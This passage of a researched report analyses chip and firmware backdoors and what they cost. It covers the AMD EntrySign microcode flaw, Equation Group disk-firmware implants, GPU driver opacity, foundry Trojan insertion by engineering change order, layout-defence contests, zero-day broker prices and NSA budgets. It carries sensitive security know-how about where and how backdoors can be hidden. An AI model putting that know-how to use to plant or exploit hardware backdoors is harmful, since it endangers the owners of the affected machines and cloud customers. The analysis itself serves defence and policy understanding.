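A signature covers a file's hash rather than the file itself, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, which was designed for a different purpose. It lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them and has not been changed. Anyone who knows the key can calculate CMAC's intermediate values and use them to adjust an altered message so that it produces the original result. Each processor needed the same key to perform the check, so an attacker who read it out of one chip could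 attack all the others that used it. The key came from a worked example in a NIST publication, and AMD had reused it from the first generation of its Zen processors until at least the fourth.

With the key, the Google team could forge public keys whose hash matched that of AMD's real one. They could also make a new update with the same signature as something AMD had signed. They published a demonstration that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They did this by loading a file into a finished chip, whereas Becker and colleagues' design for weakening a random number generator needed a change at the foundry. According to notes published with the demonstration and quoted by Solar Designer, the altered instruction also marks each number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it.

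The attack requires administrator rights on the machine, outside any virtual machine, and the altered microcode disappears when the power goes off. On an ordinary PC, someone with those rights usually has simpler ways to do harm. The flaw is more serious on rented cloud servers, where AMD's SEV-SNP technology is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine even from the cloud company's administrators, who have the rights the attack requires.

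AMD replaced the hash with a secure one and arranged for a separate security processor to install the new check before the main cores can load an update. The faulty check is in read-only microcode, so AMD can bypass it but can't erase it. AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google's report. The computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix publicly in January, before the announcement planned for 3 February 2025. AMD added its fifth Zen generation to the list of affected products that April. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a server maker's notice to its customers, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack on any system.

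The repair also shows that an update can be slow to reach machines. Operating systems can deliver most microcode updates, but Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the full fix has to come in start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Without that firmware, a machine can't load AMD's newer microcode, so even an up-to-date operating system gives it the last compatible version, from October 2025. Neither a vendor nor an attacker who hid a backdoor in an update could count on the update reaching every machine.

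AMD's use of a published example key in a security check looks either careless or suspicious. Alexander (2025), who posts as Solar Designer, attributed it to AMD not realising that the key had to be secret, which made a standard, tested key seem sensible. Any other fixed key would also have failed once someone had extracted it. This explanation is persuasive, and nothing published points to intent, so EntrySign counts as a flaw and not a backdoor. But AMD, or a thief with its signing key, could make the same change to the random-number instruction in an update that passed even the repaired check. Reading the update might not show whether the change was malicious. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* warns that benign and malicious microcode can be hard to tell apart even when all of it is available.

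### Disk firmware and the Equation Group

A hard disk has its own small processor and its own firmware, which the rest of the computer normally doesn't examine. In February 2015, Kaspersky described two versions of a module that replaced this firmware. It attributed them to the Equation Group, its name for hackers who had been active since 2001 or earlier and whom many people link to the US National Security Agency. The module ran on Windows computers that the group had already infected. It sent the disk a series of commands, many undocumented and specific to one manufacturer, to install the group's own firmware. The group could therefore replace the firmware from the victim's computer, without needing to control a manufacturer's build system or update channel.

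The implant survived reformatting because it was in the disk's firmware. A computer can't erase a disk directly. It sends commands to the firmware, which overwrites the areas that hold the user's files but doesn't overwrite itself. Reinstalling Windows only writes new files to the same areas. The module also gave the group's other programs access to hidden sectors, parts of the disk where they could keep stolen data where the operating system couldn't detect it.

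If the dates inside the files are genuine, the group compiled the older version in June 2010 and the newer one in 2013. The implants had therefore gone unnoticed by the public for more than four and a half years, and perhaps much longer, since the 2010 module was already version 3. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group's malware but only a few of the disk module. The group usually began with a small program that checked whether a victim was interesting, and it removed the infection from the machines of those who weren't. Kaspersky found the group's software while studying unrelated malware on a computer in the Middle East that at least five other groups had infected.

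The implant is a software backdoor because clean firmware would remove it. An owner could also replace the disk, so Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, overstated a little when he told Threatpost that the implant had "the ultimate resilience to removal". But the owner would first have to suspect the disk. The infected firmware would also receive its own replacement, and might report success without installing it.

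It is unclear how the group learned to write firmware for so many disks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* reports that Costin Raiu, also of Kaspersky, believed public information was not enough and the group must have had the manufacturers' source code. The digital-rights organisation EFF found too little evidence to conclude whether the manufacturers had cooperated. Raiu may have been too quick to rule out patient reverse engineering, since the microcode researchers worked out AMD's secret format without its source code, by running experiments and photographing the chip's memory.

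Zhou Hongyi gave Ma and Wu a different account of a disk attack. He said someone from a US intelligence agency broke into an American disk company and planted code in the firmware of brand-new drives. He named neither the company nor a source. Kaspersky's report describes disks reprogrammed on victims' computers, so it doesn't confirm his story.

### GPU drivers and toolkits

Zhou mainly argued that GPU drivers are too complicated, and change too often, for customers to examine every version fully. An attacker could therefore slip a backdoor into a single release without changing the hardware. Zhou suggested that such code could determine a machine's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks and record how long the machine had been running.

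Gu and colleagues, who had no part in the dispute over the H20, support the claim that much of this software is closed to inspection. Nvidia publishes the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system's core, but not of the CUDA runtime or the driver component that works directly with users' programs. Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data travels between a protected virtual machine and an H100. They assessed the security of five and marked that of the sixth, the CUDA route, as unknown because the code was closed.

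Gu and colleagues also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers, the small memories through which software sets up the chip. With the chip's protected mode switched on, 1,042 positions still returned a nonzero value. Nvidia has published no full description of what these positions do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to be accessible. Outsiders can't rule out a backdoor by reading a manual, though an undocumented register isn't evidence of one.

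Zhou's argument shows that a GPU driver would be a good place to hide a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that anyone has hidden one there. It applies equally to any large driver whose code customers can't read. The Wi-Fi example suits a laptop better than the H20, since data-centre servers seldom have Wi-Fi. A driver could still record running time by itself, but it would need a network connection to send the record anywhere, and the data centre's operator can restrict that connection.

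Yuyuantiantan argued that CUDA updates offer a regular opportunity to send instructions to a backdoor, because more than four million developers use CUDA and have to install new versions to get new features. A customer could keep an old version that its engineers had examined, but would then miss security fixes as well as new features. The old version would also be unsafe if it already contained the backdoor.

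### Code that activates hidden hardware

The security company Qianxin, which both Yuyuantiantan and Ma and Wu consulted, thought that someone who wanted a backdoor in a chip would probably combine hardware and software. Its example resembled the 500-hour kill switch, except that the circuit in the power management unit would do nothing until some piece of code passed it a remote command. The circuit would then cut the power, push the voltage into an unstable range or change the clock frequency so that the chip failed.

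Each half makes the other harder to detect. The circuit doesn't need an elaborate trigger that responds to a rare event, because the code can activate it at the right time by writing a particular value to a particular register. The code contains nothing obviously destructive, and an analyst who saw it write an unexplained number to an undocumented register might well take this for routine set-up.

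Ordinary chips already work in much the same way, for legitimate reasons. Nvidia's recent GPUs have settings called "knobs", which the Linux kernel documentation describes as a way to change a device's configuration without new firmware. One knob turns error correction on or off, and another controls the protected mode that Gu and colleagues studied. The GPU can store a knob's value and apply it the next time it starts. These knobs are declared, but if a vendor secretly added one that disabled the chip, it would have a combined backdoor with very little extra circuitry.

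A hidden switch can reduce an outsider's power over a machine. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company found an undocumented bit in the firmware of Intel's Management Engine that turns off the engine, a component many people distrust. The bit therefore removes a possible way into the machine. Qianxin nevertheless offered it to Ma and Wu as an example of a hardware backdoor, and told them that the National Security Agency might have asked Intel for it.

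The attacker may not need a secret circuit. Chips already contain circuits that lower the voltage, stop the clock or shut down idle sections, and malicious firmware could misuse them. That would be a purely software backdoor, since installing clean firmware would remove it. Combining a secret circuit with malicious software makes sense mainly when the attacker needs something the existing hardware can't do, or wants part of the backdoor to survive a clean reinstallation. The attacker would then have to get a change into the chip's layout and also control some code years later.

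### What a fixed circuit cannot do

An attacker benefits from being able to change a backdoor. The 2010 version of the Equation Group's disk module could reprogram six categories of disk and the 2013 version could reprogram twelve, so the group could keep up as its victims bought new equipment. The attacker could also add a new payload or change a trigger that investigators had discovered.

Code can also target a single victim. The disk module selected its target by serial number. Another of the group's programs derived a decryption key from an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder, so the rest of the program was unreadable on any other computer. A circuit can respond to a serial number only if its designer knows the number or leaves a way to supply it later. Otherwise the attacker can narrow the targets only by choosing which product to put the circuit in. As Yuyuantiantan pointed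 out, Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a backdoor in that chip would have affected few customers elsewhere.

Finally, an attacker can withdraw code. One of the Equation Group's main programs had a countdown timer, apparently so that it would delete itself if it received no commands for several months. A vendor that had shipped a backdoor could replace it in the next release, and most customers would install the replacement without knowing what had changed. But the vendor couldn't recall the copies that customers had kept, and those would still carry its signature.

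## What does it cost to put a backdoor into silicon?

In August 2025, Yuyuantiantan quoted an expert at Qianxin who thought a hardware backdoor that disables a chip would be fairly easy to add at the production stage, but costly. Yuyuantiantan published no cost figures. "Production stage" could mean before the masks are made, when a company can still alter the design file, or after a factory has started producing the chip. On an advanced process, making the change after production has started can cost tens of millions of dollars more.

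Putting a backdoor into a chip requires access to the design or the factory, and engineering work to devise the circuit and fit it in. Masks and manufacture also cost money. The change may delay the chip or reduce its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. The people and companies responsible will also lose something if anyone discovers the backdoor. Only engineering and manufacture have published prices, and those are for whole chips. The backdoor itself costs only what it adds to those prices, and often someone other than the attacker pays for the whole chip.

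### What a whole chip costs

The most widely quoted estimate of chip design costs comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, IBS expects a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, the most advanced on the market, to cost $725 million to design. This includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking that the design works before a factory makes it. Reports in June 2025 still used the $725 million figure but differed on what it covers. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives it as the cost of developing a single chip, which matches IBS's estimate. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) cites the same Taiwanese newspaper as TrendForce but gives it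 as the cost of bringing the whole manufacturing process into mass production.

Most companies would spend less. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* says the estimate is for a company with no existing designs to reuse, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says it probably covers a family of several chips. IBS also lowered its estimate for a chip of the 16- and 14-nanometre generation from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million by 2018. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares those two figures and leaves open whether the first was too high or the process became cheaper as it matured. It concludes that no real chip has cost as much as the published numbers, because nobody starts from scratch, but that they are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs. One start-up, Innovium, developed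 its first chip with $150 million. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* repeats a Reuters report from early 2025 that OpenAI might have spent more than $500 million designing its first AI chip.

Each new chip also needs its own mask set. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2023) puts the price of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes between 90 and 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and nearly $40 million at 3 nanometres. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, budgets $2–3 million for a 28-nanometre set and $4,500 for each wafer. TrendForce and TechNode report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000.

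A small chip on an older process can be far cheaper, because several customers can share a wafer and its masks. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) reports workshop participants' estimate that a new chip design costs $2–30 million to produce. Some argued that a few thousand dollars could be enough on a shared wafer, and one later gave the minimum order as $5,000 or $6,250, depending on the process.

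The number of chips matters as much as the price of the masks. *Mozart* (2025), a study of how to build specialised chips more cheaply, gives the usual formula:

cost per chip = cost of making each one + (one-time costs / number of chips)

The one-time costs include masks, licences, design tools and verification. A 28-nanometre mask set at $2.5 million adds $250 to each chip in a run of 10,000 but only $2.50 in a run of a million. The manufacturing cost per working chip depends on yield, the share of chips that work. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*'s example, a wafer holds about 115 chips, and each working chip costs $52 at a 75 per cent yield or $65 at 60 per cent. A backdoor that lowered yield by that much would add only $13 per working chip, but the foundry would probably investigate the cause.

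### The vendor

A vendor that adds a backdoor to its own next chip pays very little extra to manufacture it. The vendor has to buy masks anyway, and they cost about the same with a few hundred more gates on them. The circuit may fit into empty space on the chip. Even if it made the chip 0.1 per cent larger, the extra silicon would cost about $30 per $30,000 wafer, spread across all the chips on that wafer.

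The engineering is also inexpensive for such a project. King and colleagues needed only 117 more lines of design code for their shadow mode. A company would also have to hide the circuit from most of its own staff, because the people who verify the design look for behaviour that nobody specified. It could tell them about the circuit, but then more people could reveal it.

A vendor that sold the same silicon in several countries but wanted the backdoor only in chips for one of them could buy a second mask set, at up to $40 million on a 3-nanometre process. At that price, the masks would add $40 to each chip in a run of a million, but $4,000 in a run of 10,000. The vendor could instead put the circuit into every chip and enable it only in some, which would save the cost of the masks but give every customer a chance to find the circuit.

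The vendor's largest potential cost is exposure. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a 2026 panel discussion, Aki Fujimura of the mask-software company D2S recalled Nvidia's chief executive saying he could see $1 trillion in orders for GPUs. If a scandal cost the company 1 per cent of those orders, it would lose $10 billion in sales, the price of 250 of the most expensive mask sets. A government that had ordered the backdoor would bear little of this loss, so it might be more willing than the company to take the risk. Sahu suggests that so few hardware backdoors have come to light partly because the risk is too high for the payoff. That explanation seems more convincing for vendors than for a spy who can leave someone else with the damage.

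### The insider at a design-block supplier

When an engineer at a design-block supplier hides a backdoor in a block, the customers who buy the block pay for the masks, the wafers and any delay. The engineer works on a readable description of the circuit, in which signals still have names, so adding a backdoor is much easier there than at the foundry.

Software can do some of the work of inserting a backdoor. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, describe a program that searches large netlists for rarely active regions and adds pairs of triggers and payloads there. They built it to test Trojan detectors, and the additions don't change what the chip does for its user, so it isn't a ready-made attack. But an attacker also has to find such regions in a large design, and this search is becoming easier. Legitimate chip design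 is speeding up too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out, the handover of the finished design for manufacture, in nine months, and that its AI models had accelerated parts of the work.

The main expense is therefore access, which has no published price. An engineer who already has the job gets it for free. An intelligence service without such an engineer would have to recruit one or get someone hired, which might take years and could fail. The service would also have limited control over where the backdoor ended up, because the supplier's customers decide which chips the block goes into. If investigators traced the backdoor, the engineer could go to prison and the supplier could lose its business, but the service might lose only its agent.

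### The foundry employee

Foundry staff process a customer's chip layout before manufacture, and one of them could alter it then. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini laid out four encryption circuits for a 65-nanometre test chip. They then took the role of a rogue employee, working from the finished layout without the designers' netlist or timing limits.

Perez and Pagliarini inserted the Trojans with an engineering change order, an ordinary function of commercial design tools that chip companies use to correct small mistakes in a finished layout without redoing the rest. The tool requires a netlist, which they extracted from the shapes in the layout in 17 minutes. They spent another 48 minutes estimating the circuits' speed and power use, so that the Trojans would not slow the chip or draw a conspicuous amount of power. The tool then placed and wired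 all four Trojans in six minutes. The whole process took 71 minutes, whereas rebuilding the layout with the Trojans inside would have taken more than six hours.

The Trojans did not make the chip larger. Design tools have to leave gaps between cells to make room for wiring, and they plug the gaps with filler cells that do no computing. Perez and Pagliarini replaced some of the filler cells with Trojans and left the original circuits where they were. The share of the area that working cells occupied rose by about one and three percentage points in the two larger circuits, and by 11 or 12 points in the two smaller ones because each Trojan was big compared with its target.

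A foundry made the chip in 2021, and the Trojans leaked key bits through the power supply on all 25 samples. The signal was weakest in the fastest circuit, where the tool had to scatter the Trojan's parts because there were too few gaps nearby. The current steps there were less than a third as large as planned, but still readable.

The 71 minutes cover only the computer's work. Perez and Pagliarini left out the time an attacker would need to find the wires that carry the key in the layout, because it depends so much on the attacker's skill. They consider AES easy to recognise from its regular structure, but other circuits are harder. Their chip was also small. Estimating speed and power on a large one could take far longer, unless the attacker accepted rougher estimates and a greater risk of failure or discovery. Inserting the Trojan would still take about as long, because the tool changes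 only a small area. An employee might finish within a working day with a Trojan already prepared for a familiar target, but probably not if they first had to work out an unfamiliar chip.

The employee has to work quickly because foundries are busy and prepare each layout on a tight schedule. The attack takes little money because the employee already has the files, the cell library and the tools, and the customer pays for the masks. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the files could even swap existing cells for others without changing the normal mask-making process.

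### What defences add to the work

A customer can try to leave no room for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, including Pagliarini, 2025) reports on a contest that tested how well this works. The contest began in late 2022 and used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Fourteen teams registered, but only four submitted valid defences for all six encryption circuits, which suggests the work is difficult even for people who know chip design. Three experts then tried to insert 36 different Trojans into the protected layouts. Neither side could use filler cells, so the attackers did not have the easy hiding places of the 65-nanometre experiment.

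The defenders shrank the circuits, filled gaps with extra components and moved cells to break up the remaining space. In the circuit with the most free space, working cells had covered 53 per cent of the available sites, and the defenders raised this to as much as 88 per cent. The winning team left no stretch of 20 or more free sites in that circuit. The attackers still inserted a Trojan that leaks data. They made space by removing components that the circuit could do without and replacing oversized gates with smaller ones.

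A Trojan that fits may still be useless, because the layout must obey the foundry's rules on the size and spacing of shapes, and the chip must run at its intended speed. Against the three best teams, the attackers faced 108 combinations of Trojan and defender, and their automatic methods produced a faultless layout for only one. With more work after the contest, they raised that number to 18.

Many of the other layouts had few enough faults for an engineer to repair by hand. After trying some repairs, Knechtel and colleagues estimated that attackers could produce a faultless layout in about 45 per cent of cases with the contest methods and 84 per cent with the improved ones. Each automatic attempt took tens of minutes. The repairs would take extra time and skill, and a foundry employee might have little time before a supervisor asked about the delay.

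The 84 per cent figure probably overstates what attackers could achieve in practice. The organisers had told them which parts of each circuit held sensitive data and how fast the circuit had to run, and the defenders had no chance to respond to the improved methods. Nobody manufactured the altered circuits either. But the result contradicts earlier claims that a sufficiently crowded layout has no room for a Trojan.

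The organisers estimated that the attackers spent 1,080 hours on their work and the defenders 3,240. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the attackers' work would have cost $108,000 and the defenders' $324,000. The attackers produced 36 Trojans and the methods for inserting them, so a single attack that reused their work would cost less. A company would have to spend some of the defenders' amount again on each new chip. Defences of this kind make a foundry attack slower and more likely to fail, but the attack still costs far less than an advanced mask set.

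### The outsider who replaces the chip

An attacker with no access to the design or the foundry might intercept finished chips and substitute altered ones. The substitute has to do everything the original does, so the attacker must pay for most of the development of a new chip. The victim already has software for the original, which removes the largest item in IBS's estimate, but the rest still comes to $411 million for a 2-nanometre design. Most attackers couldn't afford even a third of that. Stolen design files would cut the cost, but obtaining them would mean gaining the access to the design that this attacker lacks. The attacker would also need an advanced foundry willing to manufacture a copy of another company's product without questioning the order.

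A mask set makes each chip very expensive when only a few are made. A spy who wanted 100 substitute chips would pay $25,000 per chip for a $2.5 million mask set, and $400,000 per chip for a $40 million one. Mask costs are a concern even with a military budget, because armed forces also need some legitimate chips in small numbers. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist on Semiconductor Engineering's panel, noted that there are only 19 B-2 bombers, so upgrading the fleet's electronics might take 19 chips and some spares.

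Many advanced processors now consist of several smaller chips in one package, and an outsider could replace just one of them. The cost doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of new silicon, because the new chip still has one-time costs. In an example from *CATCH* (2025), a model of chip costs, one of four such chips was newly designed and made in small numbers. It accounted for only a quarter of the silicon, but its one-time costs dominated the total.

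If the outsider could reproduce the function of a simple chip made on an old process, space on a shared wafer might cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the money would go to engineering and intercepting the shipment.

| Attacker | Access | Engineering | Masks and manufacture | Delay and lost yield | Loss if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, in its next design | Already has it | Pays for a small addition and for secrecy | Almost nothing extra | Bears its own losses | Potentially billions in sales |
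| Insider at a block supplier | Holds the job, or a sponsor pays for recruitment | Own working time | The supplier's customers pay | The customers bear the losses | Job and liberty; the employer may lose its business |
| Foundry employee, before the masks exist | Holds the job, or a sponsor pays for recruitment | Hours to months of skilled work | The foundry's customer pays | The customer and foundry bear the losses | Job and liberty; the foundry may lose customers |
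| Outsider replacing a whole chip | Pays to intercept shipments | Pays for most of a new design | Pays for everything | Bears its own losses | Loses the operation and perhaps its agents |

### When the masks already exist

A company that changes a chip after making the masks has to replace at least some of them and manufacture the chip again. Honest companies may face the same expense and delay when a new chip doesn't work. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts one attempt at making a chip on TSMC's 3-nanometre process at tens of millions of dollars and about six months, as of early 2025.

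Changing only a chip's wiring costs less and takes less time than changing its transistors, according to a reader with experience on chip teams who commented at SemiAnalysis. The upper layers of wiring have coarser patterns, and factories often hold back part-finished wafers that have no wiring yet. A change to the transistors affects many more masks, including those for the fine lower wiring, so on an advanced process it costs nearly as much as a complete new set. A Trojan that added transistors would therefore be expensive at this stage, but one that just connected spare cells, which companies often leave in a layout for late repairs, might need only new wiring masks.

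The delay could cost more than the masks. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages of 3-nanometre manufacturing capacity in 2026, so a company might have to wait for another place in the queue, with nothing to sell in the meantime. A foundry employee could hardly arrange this alone, because replacement masks need an order, a budget and an explanation.

The Qianxin expert's claim therefore holds for a vendor that decides on a backdoor after its chip is in production or needs a separate version for one market, and for an outsider who has to imitate a complex chip. It is wrong about manufacturing costs if someone changes the file before the masks are made. Yuyuantiantan's circuit that shuts a chip down after 500 hours would add almost nothing to a vendor's manufacturing costs if it were in the first layout. Adding it a year after the chip went on sale could take half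 a year and tens of millions of dollars, and chips already sold would still lack it.

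## What does a software backdoor cost, and when is it the cheaper choice?

An attacker can copy a software backdoor onto a million chips for almost nothing, because it requires no new masks or wafers. The expensive parts are writing the code, getting it onto the right machines and keeping it working there, and nobody publishes a price for those. Published figures are for related things, such as the price of an undisclosed flaw or a spy agency's yearly budget, and each leaves out part of the cost.

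### The price of an undisclosed flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that a product's vendor doesn't know about and therefore can't fix. A researcher who finds one can turn it into an exploit, a working attack, and sell it to a broker, who resells it to clients such as governments. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* surveys brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, was offering these amounts:

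| What the exploit does | Offer |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its user | $5–7 million |
| Does the same to an Android phone | $5 million |
| Does the same to a Windows computer | $1 million |
| Breaks out of a virtual machine on VMware ESXi or Microsoft Hyper-V | $500,000 |
| Raises a program's privileges on Windows or Linux | $100,000 |
| Runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device | $100,000 |
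| Runs code on a D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

TrendAI's categories don't include graphics drivers or chip firmware, so the attacks on servers are the closest comparison. For example, someone renting a virtual machine on an unpatched AMD server would have to break out of the virtual machine before using the EntrySign flaw to load altered microcode.

These prices are offers to sellers, not records of sales. SecurityWeek reported that Crowdfense offered $10,000 to $9 million per submission in 2024, and only for fully functional exploits. A Russian firm, Operation Zero, had offered up to $20 million for attacks on phones. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists Operation Zero's figure only as an offer. It treats as better established the $900,000 that the FBI reportedly paid Azimuth to get into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.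 That payment is well below the highest offers, but it covered access to only one phone, which the FBI already had.

Secrecy accounts for much of an exploit's price. TrendAI also buys flaws, but it reports them to vendors to be fixed. Its Pwn2Own contests have paid $150,000 to $250,000 for attacks on a phone's operating system, while Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for one that stays secret. According to ForkLog, Google paid people who reported flaws about $17 million in 2025, enough to buy about three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's top price.

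TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and routers are too cheap for the access they give, since attackers have used a single exploit against hundreds of victims. But the low price may just mean that such flaws are easy to find.

Someone who buys a flaw instead of planting a backdoor needs no access to the vendor, but has to take whatever researchers find. Anyone else may find the same flaw, and the vendor may remove it at any time. Someone who plants a backdoor can decide what it does and make it respond only to a secret trigger. The price of an exploit is closer to the cost of breaking into a machine than to the cost of staying there, because the buyer still has to supply the implant, the program that remains after the break-in.

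### How AI has changed the cost

Anthropic says its latest models have greatly reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws. Liverton Security's *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run* gives some of the company's figures for its model Claude Mythos. The model found one flaw for about $50, during a search that cost $20,000 in total. It also combined flaws in Linux to gain full control of a machine, at less than $2,000 for each combination. Crowdfense was offering $100,000 for a Linux privilege exploit, at least 50 times as much.

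The actual saving is smaller, because the $2,000 covers only computing. People still have to set up the search and make the result reliable enough to use on a real target. The $50 figure is also misleading by itself, because an attacker can't know in advance which part of a search will succeed and has to pay for all of it.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracked the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. An early model ran for 25 hours, cost $350 and missed the flaw. By July 2026 a model could find it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells tools for finding flaws, and it chose a flaw it already knew about. The test is therefore good evidence of how fast the cost is falling, but not of the cost of searching unfamiliar code.

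Attackers also need less skill. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, with no coding experience. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use, a much easier target than GPU firmware.

There is less evidence about the cost of writing the backdoor itself. TrendAI analysed the contents of a hacker's workstation, which leaked in 2025, and thinks the hacker was probably aligned with China. The hacker had used AI services to translate code between programming languages and to help review and debug it. This shows that attackers use AI to write code, but not how much money it saves them.

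Cheaper discovery has a drawback for attackers, because defenders can use the same models. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls an undisclosed flaw a "half-day" if AI models are already searching the software that contains it. The vendor doesn't know about the flaw yet, but anyone buying it has to assume the vendor soon will. The buyer also risks paying for something that a rival already has. D'Antoine, whose company works in offensive security, expects this to make the market more volatile. An attacker may pay less for each exploit but need new ones more often.

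So far, attackers don't seem to have lost out. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations has almost doubled. Prize money hasn't collapsed either. Pwn2Own's Irish contest paid out about $1.07 million in 2024 and, according to SecurityWeek, $1.2 million in 2026, although the two contests had different targets.

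AI reduces the cost of gaining access much less. An attacker still has to get the backdoor signed, and may first have to spend years earning other programmers' trust, as the XZ Utils attacker did.

### What the NSA budgeted

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for weaknesses as well as looking for them. A leaked budget request, *SIGINT Enabling* (2014), describes a project that worked with technology companies, openly or covertly, to make their products easier to spy on. The project cost $298.6 million in the 2011 financial year and $275.4 million in 2012. The agency requested $254.9 million for 2013, about 84 per cent of it for contract services. The project had only 141 civilian posts.

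These sums, which journalists often quote as the price of the NSA's backdoors, also paid for partnerships with telephone companies, influence over encryption standards and research on new mobile networks. The budget doesn't show how many products the agency altered, so nobody can work out a price for each. The reason it gives for the project is that flaws were becoming harder and more expensive to find and exploit. If the NSA had arranged a weakness itself, it would know exactly what to exploit, while the product would still look secure to everyone else.

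The effort also targeted hardware. The Stringer's *The U.S. Secret State* quotes a New York Times report that the agency had got into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. We therefore can't conclude from the budget that software backdoors are cheaper than hardware ones.

Cole (2013) discusses a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million under a secret contract that made a suspect random number generator the default in one of RSA's products. Cole calls the payment a bribe, but RSA denied agreeing to weaken its products. If the report is right, the NSA paid slightly more than Crowdfense's highest offer for an exploit, and RSA itself would distribute the weakness to its customers.

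A second budget request, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *GENIE*, is more useful for comparing methods. GENIE was the NSA's project for breaking into computers and networks, and the request for 2013 was $651.7 million. Its staff usually broke in remotely, "to maximize agility and minimize risk and cost". They sent people to place hardware or altered software only when remote access was impossible. The NSA could do either, so it evidently regarded remote software as cheaper and more flexible. But the hardware was mostly extra equipment placed in or near the target, so we can infer little from this preference about circuits built into a chip.

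The cost per target depends heavily on what counts as a target. According to the same document, GENIE was meant to have 85,000 to 96,000 implants around the world by the end of the year, which works out at about $7,000 to $8,000 of the budget for each. Only 9,000 to 10,000 were to be active, at $65,000 to $72,000 each. The agency expected to cite 750 to 800 in its intelligence reports, at more than $800,000 each. These figures are rough because they divide one year's budget among implants placed over several years, and because some of the money went on hardware and field operations.

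### What the ANT catalogue leaves out

The NSA's *ANT Product Data*, which *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013, is a set of catalogue pages from 2008 and 2009. It describes spying tools for the agency's hackers and gives unit prices for both hardware and software.

| Item | Description | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug containing a computer and a radio | $20,300 (50 for $1,015,000) |
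| FIREWALK | Network socket that copies and inserts traffic | $10,740 (50 for $537,000) |
| TRINITY | Tiny computer for use inside other implants | $6,250 (100 for $625,000) |
| SURLYSPAWN | Keyboard tap that an operator reads by radar | $30 |
| SOMBERKNAVE | Program that connects an isolated Windows computer over Wi-Fi | $50,000 |
| IRATEMONK | Altered hard-disk firmware | $0 |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Altered start-up firmware for Dell servers | $0 |
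| JETPLOW | Altered firmware for Cisco firewalls | $0 |

The catalogue's hardware often costs thousands of dollars and its software is often free, but there are exceptions. SURLYSPAWN is hardware and costs $30 because it is a simple circuit that reflects a radar signal. The radar unit costs extra. SOMBERKNAVE is software and costs $50,000, and the catalogue gives no reason for the price. Two other programs, IRONCHEF and GINSU, are free but work only with a separate hardware implant.

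Most of the price of the larger devices is for equipment. COTTONMOUTH-I contains a TRINITY computer and a HOWLERMONKEY radio. The radio costs $750 when bought in an order of 40, according to the catalogue entry reproduced in *HOWLERMONKEY* (Schneier, 2014), and the two parts together cost $7,000, about a third of the price of the finished plug. Fitting everything into a USB connector presumably accounts for much of the rest. FIREWALK was still a prototype, according to its entry in Schneier's series, and early units tend to be expensive. None of these devices changes a chip's own circuitry, so the catalogue gives no price for a hardware backdoor.

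A unit price is the cost of supplying one more copy, which for software is practically zero, however much the first copy cost. The NSA's catalogue listed DROPOUTJEEP, an implant for the iPhone, at $0 while the agency was still developing it. That price left out the cost of the programmers and of the person who would have to get close to the phone to install the first version.

The GENIE budget gives an idea of the spending that the catalogue's zero prices leave out. Deployable Tools, one part of the project, was due to receive about $329 million in 2013. That money can't be divided among the catalogue's entries, because it paid for many tools, including some for attacking hardware, and came several years after the catalogue. Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* adds that the agency itself designed most of the tools it used, which would explain why there was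 no supplier's price to pass on.

### The cost of keeping a backdoor working

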